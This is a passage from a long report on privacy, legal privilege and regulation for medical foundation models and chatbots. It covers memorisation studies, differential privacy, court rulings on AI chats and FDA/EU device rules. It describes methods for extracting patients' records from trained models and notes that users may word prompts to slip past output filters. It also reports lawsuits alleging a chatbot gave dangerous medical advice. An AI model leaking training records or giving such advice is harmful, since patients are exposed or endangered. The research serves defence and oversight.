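Even a person who already has the letter can learn something from this that the letter didn't mention, for example if the clinic treats only people with HIV.

### What someone must know, and what they find out

Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, judge a leak by what someone must already know to trigger it and by what it reveals. That person may know nothing about any particular patient, or may have information linked to one, such as a medication list. The leaked information may identify a patient by itself, as a name does, or only when combined with other facts.

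In one of their invented scenarios, a company releases a model that generates brain scans for research and teaching. The training scans had no names attached. A user asks for a scan of a common type "with mild motion artifact", and one of the images is a near-copy of a real patient's scan. Anyone could trigger this leak, but a scan without a name reveals little to a stranger. The risk grows if someone knows that the training scans came from one hospital's tumour clinic, or already has a scan of the patient to compare it with.

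In another scenario, a hospital has bought a note-drafting tool whose training data included old discharge summaries with names left in. A doctor starts to type that a patient should follow up with cardiology, and accepts the tool's suggestion for the rest of the line. The suggestion contains another doctor's name, an appointment next Tuesday, a phone number and "John D.", all copied from a different patient's summary. This leak identifies John D. outright, although at first only hospital staff can see it. It is also a medical error, because the first patient's record now contains somebody else's appointment.

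The framework sorts leaks by how worrying they are but doesn't estimate how often they happen. Researchers have to estimate that by training models on records and then trying to extract the records.

### How much do real models leak?

The brain scan scenario is realistic. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained two image generators on 1,000 brain scans and had each produce 1,000 scans. The generators reproduced 25% and 31% of the training scans, and copies made up 37% and 51% of their output. A detection program counted two scans as copies if their similarity passed a threshold, which the researchers set so that 5% of the training scans would have a "copy" among real scans that the generators had never seen. Coincidence therefore explains only a small part of the result. But the training set was small, and the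 researchers found that larger ones reduced memorisation.

People with unusual conditions may be the most exposed. *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* describes a model that generated tumours more similar to those in its training scans than the healthy anatomy it generated, probably because each tumour has a more distinctive shape and position. Its developers concluded that the model wasn't memorising scans, but acknowledged that researchers have no standard criterion for memorisation.

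In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test on written notes. They further trained an open model with nine billion parameters on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small US family practices, with names left in. They then had it write notes about particular patients, varying how much information they gave it.

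When they gave it only facts such as a patient's age, sex and occupation, about 5% of the average generated note was copied text. They then gave it the details an appointment reminder might show: the patient's name and date of birth, the visit date, the doctor and the practice. With these details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained passages copied from that patient's real notes, drawn from 2.8 different notes on average.

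The next table shows how well the generated notes separated patients with a sensitive diagnosis from those without one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last column shows how much higher the average was for patients in the training data than for similar patients outside it.

| What the attacker knows | HIV | Abortion | Average of six diagnoses | Gain from being in the training data |
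|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, occupation and family | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, with name | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, with name and some medications | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Appointment details | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

Public facts about a patient revealed almost nothing beyond what the model could have guessed, but appointment details revealed a lot. A receptionist, a billing clerk or an abusive partner might have those details.

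Several design choices made leaks more likely or more visible. Every patient in the training data had at least one of the six sensitive diagnoses, and the model saw each note three times. The scores also cover only the generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis, which on average were about a third of the notes for HIV and abortion. Ronaghi and colleagues did not turn the model into a chatbot, a step that might have suppressed the copying or made it easier to request. They present their results as proof that such leaks can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do.

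*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports leaks after a more ordinary kind of adaptation, fine-tuning a model to diagnose disease. The model was trained on 10,000 inpatient records, again with identifiers left in, and reproduced 3,192 pieces of identifying information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 places. Stopping the training sooner would have reduced the copying but also made the model less useful. In a similar model, copying had risen sharply by the third or fourth pass through the records, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

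### When copying is a coincidence

Text that matches a patient's record isn't always a leak, because much medical writing is standard. In Ronaghi and colleagues' study, 36% of the copied text was template wording, such as a list of symptoms that the patient didn't have, and 45% of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes.

Models can match text in records they were never trained on. Li and colleagues gave models the first 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of a record and looked for exact matches of 30 tokens in what followed. Their measure of copying was 28–31% for models trained on the records and 7–9% for the same models before that training, so about a quarter of the apparent copying would have occurred anyway. When given only the first 50 tokens, the models matched nothing before the training and 2–5% after it.

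A fair test thus needs patients whose records the model has never seen. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, using a small model trained on the coded records, but not the written notes, of 228,508 hospital patients. They selected people with depression, gave the model just enough of each record to single out the patient, and had it continue the record 20 times. The version that best predicted new records produced a depression diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for patients in the training data and 16.8% for patients outside it. Without the second group, the 16.4% might have looked like a leak.

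In another test, they added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record before training another copy of the model. The label has nothing to do with the patient's health, so the model can recover it only by memorising it. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the model scored 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500 for others, so it had memorised a little. A model they deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients scored 1.000, which shows that the test detects heavy memorisation.

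These results are compatible with the much larger leaks from written notes, because Stibbe and colleagues' model was nearly 200 times smaller, its records contained no names or free text, and the researchers deliberately gave it very short prompts. A hospital can't assume that either result applies to its own model.

### Limiting what one record can change

Removing identifying details before training gives only partial protection. When Li and colleagues read 200 of their model's outputs, they found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive details, including histories of alcohol and drug use, that don't count as standard identifiers. Developers can also filter the output, but the information stays in the model, and a determined user may find a wording that gets past the filter.

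Differential privacy is stronger because it limits how much any one patient's records can affect the finished model. Take two sets of training data, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one patient's records are missing from *D*′. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

The probability of any result with the patient included can be at most exp(*ε*) times its probability without them, plus a tiny allowance *δ*. Here exp(*ε*) is about 2.718 raised to the power *ε*. The same limit applies when the two data sets are swapped. To achieve this, developers cap how much each record can change the parameters at each training step, then add random noise.

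A smaller *ε* gives better protection. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient was in the training data. If *δ* is zero, nothing the attacker learns from the model can raise that probability above exp(*ε*)/(1 + exp(*ε*)). This limit is 52% when *ε* is 0.1, 73% when it is 1 and 99% when it is 5, so a product maker who advertises "differential privacy" without giving *ε* promises very little.

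The noise reduces accuracy. When a hospital publishes how many of its patients have a certain disease, adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most one, and the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/*ε*. With *ε* at 0.1, the published figure is off by about 10. This hardly matters for 2,000 patients with diabetes, but for 20 patients with a rare disease it is an error of 50%. Language models lose accuracy too. Google reports that VaultGemma, a small language model it trained from scratch with differential privacy and released in 2025, performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

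The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' data had an average of 14 notes each. If a developer protects each note with an *ε* of 0.1, the *ε* for a patient with 14 notes is 1.4, and an attacker's maximum success rate rises from 52% to 80%.

### What privacy law covers

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers health information held by organisations such as hospitals and insurers, and by companies that handle it for them. It usually does not protect a patient who describes a lump to a consumer chatbot.

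Hospitals can share data much more freely once they have de-identified it, and Tonekaboni and colleagues describe the two ways to de-identify it. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert documents that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Under Safe Harbor, which is more common, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and phone numbers, and must have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone.

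The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a broader test, under which data is personal if someone could reasonably link it to an individual using the means available to the recipient. The same brain scan could therefore be anonymous to a stranger but personal to a radiologist who has the original on file. Under this test, replacing names with code numbers usually isn't enough to exempt data from the law. Health data also gets extra protection.

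Neither law states how much a model may leak. Both were written mainly for records that someone collects, stores and passes on. Whether a model reveals a record depends on who is asking and what they already know, so checking the training data cannot determine this in advance. HIPAA gives no number for a "very small" risk, and the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks but sets no limit on memorisation.

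Safe Harbor also gives cautious hospitals a reason not to test whether a model reproduces patients' details. If a hospital's own test shows that it does, the hospital may no longer be able to say that it has no actual knowledge of the problem, although Tonekaboni and colleagues consider the law on this uncertain. They would rather match safeguards to each use than set a single technical limit, but they want clear criteria for when a leak requires action. They also acknowledge that stealing a hospital's files is often an easier way to get medical secrets than questioning a model.

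### What lawyers owe their clients

For lawyers, the greater danger comes from what people type into the models. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, generally require a lawyer to get a client's informed consent before revealing anything relating to the case, and to make reasonable efforts to prevent leaks. Under the Association's 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI, a lawyer needs that consent before entering information about the case into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough.

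Privilege, the protection against disclosure in court, is narrower than confidentiality. It covers only what lawyer and client tell each other in confidence for the purpose of legal advice. If a witness tells a lawyer that the client has cancer, the lawyer must keep the information confidential, but it isn't privileged. A related rule, the work product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

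### Can the other side read your chats?

On 10 February 2026, two US federal courts reached opposite results on whether these rules protect conversations with a chatbot.

The New York case concerned Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accuse of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Once he knew he was a target, he used Claude to work out possible defences, though his lawyers had not suggested doing so. FBI agents later seized from his home 31 documents recording those exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read them, and published his reasons a week later.

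Claude isn't a lawyer, so the exchanges weren't between lawyer and client. They weren't confidential either, because Anthropic's consumer privacy policy allowed the company to train on chats and disclose them to others, including regulators. Rakoff thought it a closer call whether Heppner was seeking legal advice, but decided that he wasn't, because his lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged. When Heppner typed in what his lawyers had told him, he also gave up any privilege in that information. The documents weren't work product, since no lawyer had prepared or requested them.

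In Michigan, Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco without a lawyer, and the company demanded everything about her use of AI in the case. Patti (2026) rejected the demand in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*. He held that the work product rule protects material whether a party or the party's lawyer prepared it. A person gives up that protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one. He reasoned that AI programs "are tools, not persons", so using ChatGPT does not give up the protection.

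The judges disagree about whether people who act without a lawyer's direction can create work product, but their rulings don't conflict on privilege. Patti didn't hold that Warner's chats were privileged, and privilege would have required a lawyer, which Warner didn't have. Later rulings have favoured Patti's side on work product. According to the law firm Jones Walker, a Texas business court protected a litigant's ChatGPT conversations on 3 June, and a New York state court did the same the next day. *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (Kelly, Pencook and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Texas litigant still has to disclose which of the other side's documents went into ChatGPT. All of these decisions come from trial courts, and other judges are free to reject them.

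Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call Rakoff's ruling flawed and say it threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide. They ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would also lose privilege. *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, from the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association, defends the ruling on the grounds that a chatbot is more like someone to talk to than a piece of software. That view fairly describes how people use chatbots, but it would give the least protection to people who use one because they can't afford a lawyer.

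Even Rakoff suggested the result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, since it might then have counted as their agent. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists other questions he left open, including a lawyer's own use of AI, tools that aren't open to the public, and companies with different privacy policies.

### Consumer accounts, no-retention contracts and local hosting

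Someone using a consumer account depends on the company's terms, which vary and can change. Many companies let users opt out of training on their chats, but opting out doesn't stop the company from storing them.

Deleting a chat may not remove it either. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by news publishers and authors, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had deleted. The duty to keep new chats ended that September. In January 2026 the court considered 20 million stored conversations, which, according to *National Law Review's Your AI Conversations Are Not Privileged (2026)*, OpenAI would probably be compelled to hand over. OpenAI was to remove identifying details first, but software can miss some of them, as Li and colleagues found with medical records.

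The preservation order didn't cover business customers whose contracts said OpenAI would not retain their data. Under such a contract, OpenAI processes the text and then discards it, so it has nothing to hand over later. A hospital or law firm has to trust OpenAI to comply and, if it uses another company's product built on the model, check that this company doesn't keep its own copy. US hospitals also need a contract that binds OpenAI to HIPAA's rules.

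Some courts now require arrangements like this. Smith (2026), writing for the legal software company Everlaw, reports in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* that a court barred the parties from putting case documents into "open-loop" tools and required closed ones instead. But paying for a business account doesn't guarantee privilege. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that Rakoff's reasoning extends to some business services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions, and advises companies to have lawyers oversee that use.

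With local hosting, a hospital or firm runs the model on its own computers, so the text never reaches an AI company. It has to secure and maintain the system itself, and it can use only models that developers let people download, which excludes the leading versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A court can still order the firm to hand over its records of the chats. The FBI got Heppner's documents from his home, not from Anthropic, so neither local hosting nor a no-retention contract would have stopped agents from getting them, though either might have strengthened his claim that they were confidential.

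Local hosting also doesn't prevent a model from repeating what it learned in training. If a hospital fine-tunes its local model on old discharge summaries that still contain names and phone numbers, one patient's phone number can appear in another patient's note.

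## What do regulators ask of medical products built on these models?

Privacy law limits what companies can do with a patient's records, but it doesn't require anyone to show that a model gives good medical advice. Medical device law does require this for some products built on foundation models, but it doesn't cover many others, including the most widely used.

### What makes software a medical device

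In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, regardless of the technology. An app that measures a runner's pulse for training isn't a device, but it becomes one if the maker advertises it as a way to detect a dangerous heart rhythm.

Congress narrowed the definition in 2016 to exclude software for hospital administration, for keeping patient records and for encouraging a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Congress also excluded some decision-support software, which gives recommendations to a health professional, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for them. The table applies these rules to five products.

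| Product | Probably a device? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that only drafts visit notes | No | It helps to keep records |
| Tool that suggests treatments to doctors and shows the guideline behind each | No | The doctor can review the basis |
| App that encourages healthy people to sleep more | No | It has no link to disease |
| Chatbot that tells patients whether to go to hospital | Yes | Patients aren't health professionals |
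| Software that marks abnormalities on chest X-rays | Yes | The exclusion doesn't cover image analysis |

Drafting and summarising are among doctors' most common uses of AI, so the FDA never reviews much of what they use. Hospitals have to check the unreviewed tools themselves. A tool that writes visit notes may become a medical device if its maker adds suggested diagnoses. In *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring advises makers of documentation tools that also generate clinical content to reconsider whether those tools are exempt.

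The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class II devices, which carry moderate risk, usually go through the 510(k) route. Makers of low- or moderate-risk products with no equivalent already on sale can use the De Novo route. Class III devices need full approval based on clinical evidence. The Congressional Research Service reports about 1,450 authorised AI-enabled devices, most of which came through 510(k).

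### Where this leaves general chatbots

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini constantly answer medical questions without FDA authorisation. Their developers offer them for general use, and when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. When deciding whether a product is a medical device, the FDA can consider how the company designs and promotes it as well as any such disclaimer. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that even the agency's latest paper on the subject leaves open which functions count as devices.

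A company can avoid FDA review by promising less about what its product does. A start-up that promises to help patients adjust their insulin must satisfy the FDA before selling its product, while patients can already ask ChatGPT for the same help, even though the start-up's product will probably have had more testing for that purpose.

General chatbots may instead be challenged in court, after they have allegedly caused harm. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states.

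### What the FDA cleared in UpDoc

On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes. The company announced the clearance six months later and, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), described the app as the first medical device software to use large language models that talk to patients. The FDA's records confirm the clearance but do not mention a language model.

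Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* describes an insulin-dosing app in which a language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm sets the dose. A clinician first enters a treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, and the rules for adjusting them. The patient then reports blood glucose, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by voice, chat or typing, and the algorithm calculates the next dose from the clinician's plan. An adjustment can't exceed 20% unless the clinician chooses otherwise. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

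The FDA found UpDoc substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator without UpDoc's chat feature. UpDoc's maker tested the software and its security, and studied whether patients and clinicians could use it safely, but did no clinical testing, according to the FDA's published summary.

That is easier to defend for the dose calculation than for the conversation. If a patient says "one-eighty" and the app records 108, the algorithm will follow the plan correctly but give the wrong dose. The published records give no error rate for recording what patients say.

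People disagree about whether UpDoc counts as a generative AI device. Two weeks before the company's announcement, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any. The agency had, however, given "breakthrough" status, which can speed up review, to a patient-facing application from RecovryAI. Even after the announcement, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Either way, UpDoc's maker got its product cleared by keeping the language model out of the medical decision, so the clearance is a poor guide to how the FDA would treat a model that gives the advice itself.

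### The FDA's two measures of risk

The FDA took up that harder problem in August 2026 in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it doesn't change policy or specify what evidence makers should submit.

The paper suggests judging risk on two axes. The first is how independently the product acts:

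1. It gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
2. It directs someone to act, for example by strongly recommending emergency care.
3. It acts under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts alone.

The second axis is how much harm an incorrect output could cause, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA paper's examples. Among products that only give advice, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, but telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high-risk. Among products that act on their own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because that treatment can cause fatal bleeding.

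Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. An output may also count as riskier when it goes to a patient rather than a doctor, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. For chatbots, the FDA would consider how a whole conversation might develop, since one that begins with general information can end by telling the patient what to do.

The scheme has large gaps. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the two axes relate to the three existing device classes.

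### Ten things to test

The FDA modeled its approach to testing on how doctors qualify. Since no test can cover everything a user might type, a maker would test the product on a range of competencies, then check it in more realistic conditions.

The first stage is benchmarking, which means running large numbers of tests without involving patients. The maker would test the finished product, not the foundation model alone. It would choose from these ten elements according to the product's use and risk:

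| Element | What testers would check |
|---|---|
| Emergencies | It recognises them in time without sending everyone to hospital |
| Scope | It resists manipulation and stays on its task, but doesn't refuse too much |
| Uncertainty | It admits doubt and refers the user to a clinician when necessary |
| Clinical knowledge | It follows current guidelines and knows which drugs interact |
| Gathering information | It asks follow-up questions and doesn't settle on a diagnosis too early |
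| Calculation | It gets units right and adjusts doses for weight or kidney function |
| Communication | People understand it, and it doesn't pressure them or encourage blind reliance |
| Consistency | Its answers survive repetition, rewording and long conversations |
| Subgroups | It works for people of different backgrounds, dialects, accents and reading levels |
| Acting as an agent | It plans safely, notices when a tool fails and gets approval before irreversible steps |

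The last element applies only to products that carry out multi-step tasks. Privacy isn't on the list, so a product could satisfy all ten elements and still repeat a patient's phone number from its training data.

The maker would set the pass marks in advance, and the people marking the answers would have to be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. A language model could do the marking on the same condition. But even a commercially independent model can make the same mistakes as the product, so doctors should check some of its marking.

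The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA is also asking whether qualified third parties could hold hidden test sets, which would reduce the risk of contamination.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) argues that pass marks should come from a specification of what the product must do, and that the FDA has skipped the question of how to write one for a product whose outputs vary and whose model keeps changing. Without a specification, a maker can set a precise pass mark for emergencies and still have no agreed definition of a good answer.

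### Five ways to confirm the results

Because a product that does well on written cases can still do badly with patients, the FDA suggests five kinds of clinical confirmation, in rising order of rigour:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The maker runs the product on information from past patients.
2. **Shadow deployment.** The product runs during live care, but nobody uses its output to treat the patient.
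3. **Standardised patients.** Trained actors describe symptoms to it.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge its output on real cases.
5. **Prospective study.** Researchers follow patients while they or their clinicians use it, perhaps in a randomised trial.

The FDA would not require a prospective study for every product, which makes sense for a tool that gives a doctor low-risk information. But shadow deployment suits chatbots poorly, because patients can't see the replies and so there is no conversation to test. Actors playing patients can reply, but they have learned their symptoms from a script and aren't frightened or in pain.

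Wilson Sonsini lists several comparisons the FDA is considering for these products, including a panel of qualified clinicians, typical clinicians in practice, and the care a patient would get without the product. Makers might test the clinician and the product as a team, depending on how the product is used.

### Less proof before sale, closer monitoring afterwards

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before it goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker might rerun the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the model changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance as the patients or data change. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring.

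Innolitics strongly favours relying less on studies before sale and more on monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has an interest in cheaper approval because it helps companies get FDA clearance, but it is right that evidence about one version goes out of date.

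The trade also means more patients use the product before anyone knows how often it fails. The FDA presented the paper as part of the administration's effort to get new medical products to market faster, so there will be pressure to accept it. Yet Lenz reports that the agency has offered similar flexibility for other devices in written guidance but has been reluctant to grant it in practice.

### When the model changes

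A maker normally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety. Since 2022 the law has allowed an exception, the predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

UpDoc has such a plan. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the company may add newly approved insulins, support Spanish or Mandarin, and let patients enter data in new ways, among other changes. Updated versions must pass every automated test and leave the core dosing decisions unchanged. The plan doesn't mention replacing the language model.

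These plans work best for changes the maker controls. The FDA asks how makers should find out about and respond to updates by the foundation model's developer. A contract could require the developer to give advance notice and access to a fixed version. Innolitics has also proposed running the same tests every night, which could reveal a change the developer didn't announce.

According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), product makers may be unable to see how a model's developer trained and tested it, or what its limits are. The FDA has suggested a voluntary master file, in which the developer would confidentially describe to the agency the model's design, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and its results for different groups. The developer could also promise to give notice of updates. Product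 makers could then refer to the file, with permission, when they apply to the FDA.

A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the maker would still have to prove its own product safe. The file might also leave the FDA knowing about a weakness that the maker can't see. The bigger problem is that developers have little reason to file one. The FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose", and a company with hundreds of millions of chatbot users may not care much about a few device makers.

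### One product through the whole scheme

Suppose a start-up builds a triage chatbot on another company's model to advise adults how soon to seek care for their symptoms. It counts as a medical device because it gives medical advice directly to patients. On the FDA's axes, it directs action and a mistake could be fatal, so it would need strong evidence even though it never treats anyone.

The start-up picks nine of the ten elements, leaving out the one for agents because the chatbot doesn't book appointments. Its tests include 2,000 independent emergency cases, and the chatbot underrates 40 of them, or 2%, which is within the pass mark.

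To confirm the result, the start-up hires actors and runs the chatbot on 20,000 past calls to a nurse's advice line. If 2% of callers had an emergency, that gives only 400 emergencies. The chatbot misses eight of them, again 2%, but the true miss rate could be from about 1% to 4%. Narrowing the range to between 1.5% and 2.5% would take roughly 3,000 emergencies, or 150,000 calls.

The FDA could accept the wider range and require monitoring. Suppose clinicians then review 500 random conversations a month. In a year they would see about 120 emergencies and should expect to find two or three that the chatbot missed. If an update doubled the miss rate to 4%, they should expect about five, which could easily happen by chance even at the old rate, so they probably wouldn't notice the change.

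Rerunning the benchmark would work much better. Misses would rise from about 40 to 80, far too large an increase to be due to chance. But the benchmark can detect a change only on the kinds of case it contains, so the start-up should also trace patients whom the chatbot told to wait and who were in hospital within two days. If the start-up has no access to hospital records, monitoring is a weak substitute for a larger study before sale.

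### What the commenters disagree about

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by early November, and the advice varied widely, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. One dispute is over who should be responsible for a product's performance. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their tools. The AMA, the largest US doctors' association, has separately called for risk-based oversight.

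Industry worries more about rules that delay products. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks the FDA to refine them and not to regulate software that the law doesn't define as a device. It warns that a badly calibrated framework could discourage investment and keep useful tools from patients.

The Chamber also wants clinician oversight to be central to the rules, which is hard to reconcile with the providers' position. If regulators approve a product on the assumption that a doctor will catch its errors, the case for its safety depends partly on the doctor. In experiments, doctors given flawed AI advice often followed it. A maker that relies on doctors' review should therefore have to test how well that review works, and the FDA's idea of testing the clinician and product together would do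 that.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients also commented. They have the most at stake in when evidence is collected. Someone who can't get an appointment may benefit from a chatbot that reaches the market a year earlier, but patients also bear the harm if monitoring finds a flaw late.

The FDA may not have the power to do everything in the paper, and the agency expressly leaves that question open. Lenz thinks that the proposed testing before sale fits existing processes, but that closer monitoring may need new powers. Congress has asked the FDA to report on what legal changes it needs to oversee AI devices after deployment, although some interested groups consider its current powers adequate.

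Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. In the US, states license doctors and the FDA regulates products. A system that diagnoses and prescribes without supervision resembles both a doctor and a product, so it might have to satisfy both state licensing officials and the FDA.

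The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and Covington notes that the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the agency developed policy through decisions on individual products. For example, it accepted the first change control plans in about 2020, before Congress had authorised them.

### The European Union

EU device law also depends on intended use, so a general chatbot can fall outside it. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally at least Class IIa, the second of four classes. It moves up to Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From Class IIa upwards, makers need approval from a notified body instead of certifying their own products. Notified bodies are usually private organisations that a national government has authorised to assess devices. The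 triage chatbot would probably be in Class IIb or III.

The AI Act adds a second set of rules. It bans a few uses of AI and imposes strict duties on high-risk systems and lighter ones on some others. A medical device that uses AI is generally high-risk if a notified body must assess it. The Act also lists high-risk uses that don't depend on product law, such as triaging emergency patients and assisting judges.

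Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the product's life, check the quality of their data, keep technical records, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The systems must also be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Hospitals have duties too, including assigning competent staff to oversee the systems.

The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An insulin app that needs assessment by a notified body must comply with device law now but has until August 2028 to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Manufacturers have complained that the two laws overlap, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which those requirements would not apply to them directly.

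The AI Act already requires some of the disclosure that the FDA wants developers to make voluntarily. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them and explain the models' capabilities and limits to companies that build on them. That helps product makers more directly than a confidential file at the FDA would. But the duty isn't specific to medicine, so a maker may still not learn how often the model gets a child's dose wrong. The Act also has its own provision for pre-agreed changes, so a maker that describes a change at the first assessment doesn't need a new assessment when it makes the change.

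### The United Kingdom

Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), is still revising its approach. Its rules derive from an older EU directive that puts much medical software in the lowest class, so makers can certify it themselves. The MHRA has planned to move more software into higher classes. In 2025, stricter requirements took effect for monitoring devices after sale, and the agency set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare.

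The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with companies to find ways to test products that existing rules fit badly. The first group of products included a tool that answers clinicians' questions by retrieving information from medical guidelines, and a later group included AI note-taking.

Note-taking tools are more likely to count as medical devices in Britain than in the US. NHS England's 2025 guidance treats software that uses generative AI to summarise consultations as likely to be a medical device. However, registration in the lowest class can be enough, and at that level no outside body has to check how often the notes omit details such as allergies.

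## How do hospitals check these products themselves?

A tool that only drafts visit notes can reach doctors before any regulator has examined it. This was already true in the US, and Britain moved the same way in July 2026. Earlier British guidance had treated such tools as likely medical devices, but the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) says that a tool is not a medical device if it only summarises what the doctor and patient said and the clinician checks the summary.

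As in the US, adding suggested diagnoses can turn the tool into a medical device. So can advertising that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", even if the maker adds a disclaimer. Hospitals and suppliers have to check the tools that fall outside device law themselves. In a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA remind hospitals that they remain responsible for using these tools safely.

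### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. The claim is about what the system will or won't do, where, and how often. The evidence might be test results or audits. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, such as why 300 notes from last spring are a good guide to next winter's. A good case also lists the reasons for doubt, which engineers call defeaters, and what anyone has done about them.

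In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe two ways to build such a case for a system that contains AI. One is to train and test the AI until people can trust it. The other is to assume that it will sometimes fail and surround it with simpler systems, called guards, that catch the failures. They favour guards because nobody understands how these models work internally well enough to rule out failures, and testing alone is enough only for everyday risks.

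A guard in a hospital might be a short program that compares the allergies in a draft note with those in the patient's record. Engineers can check everything it does. But no short program can determine whether a note accurately records why a patient was worried about a headache, so guards will cover only some of the hazards.

### A worked example: the invented allergy

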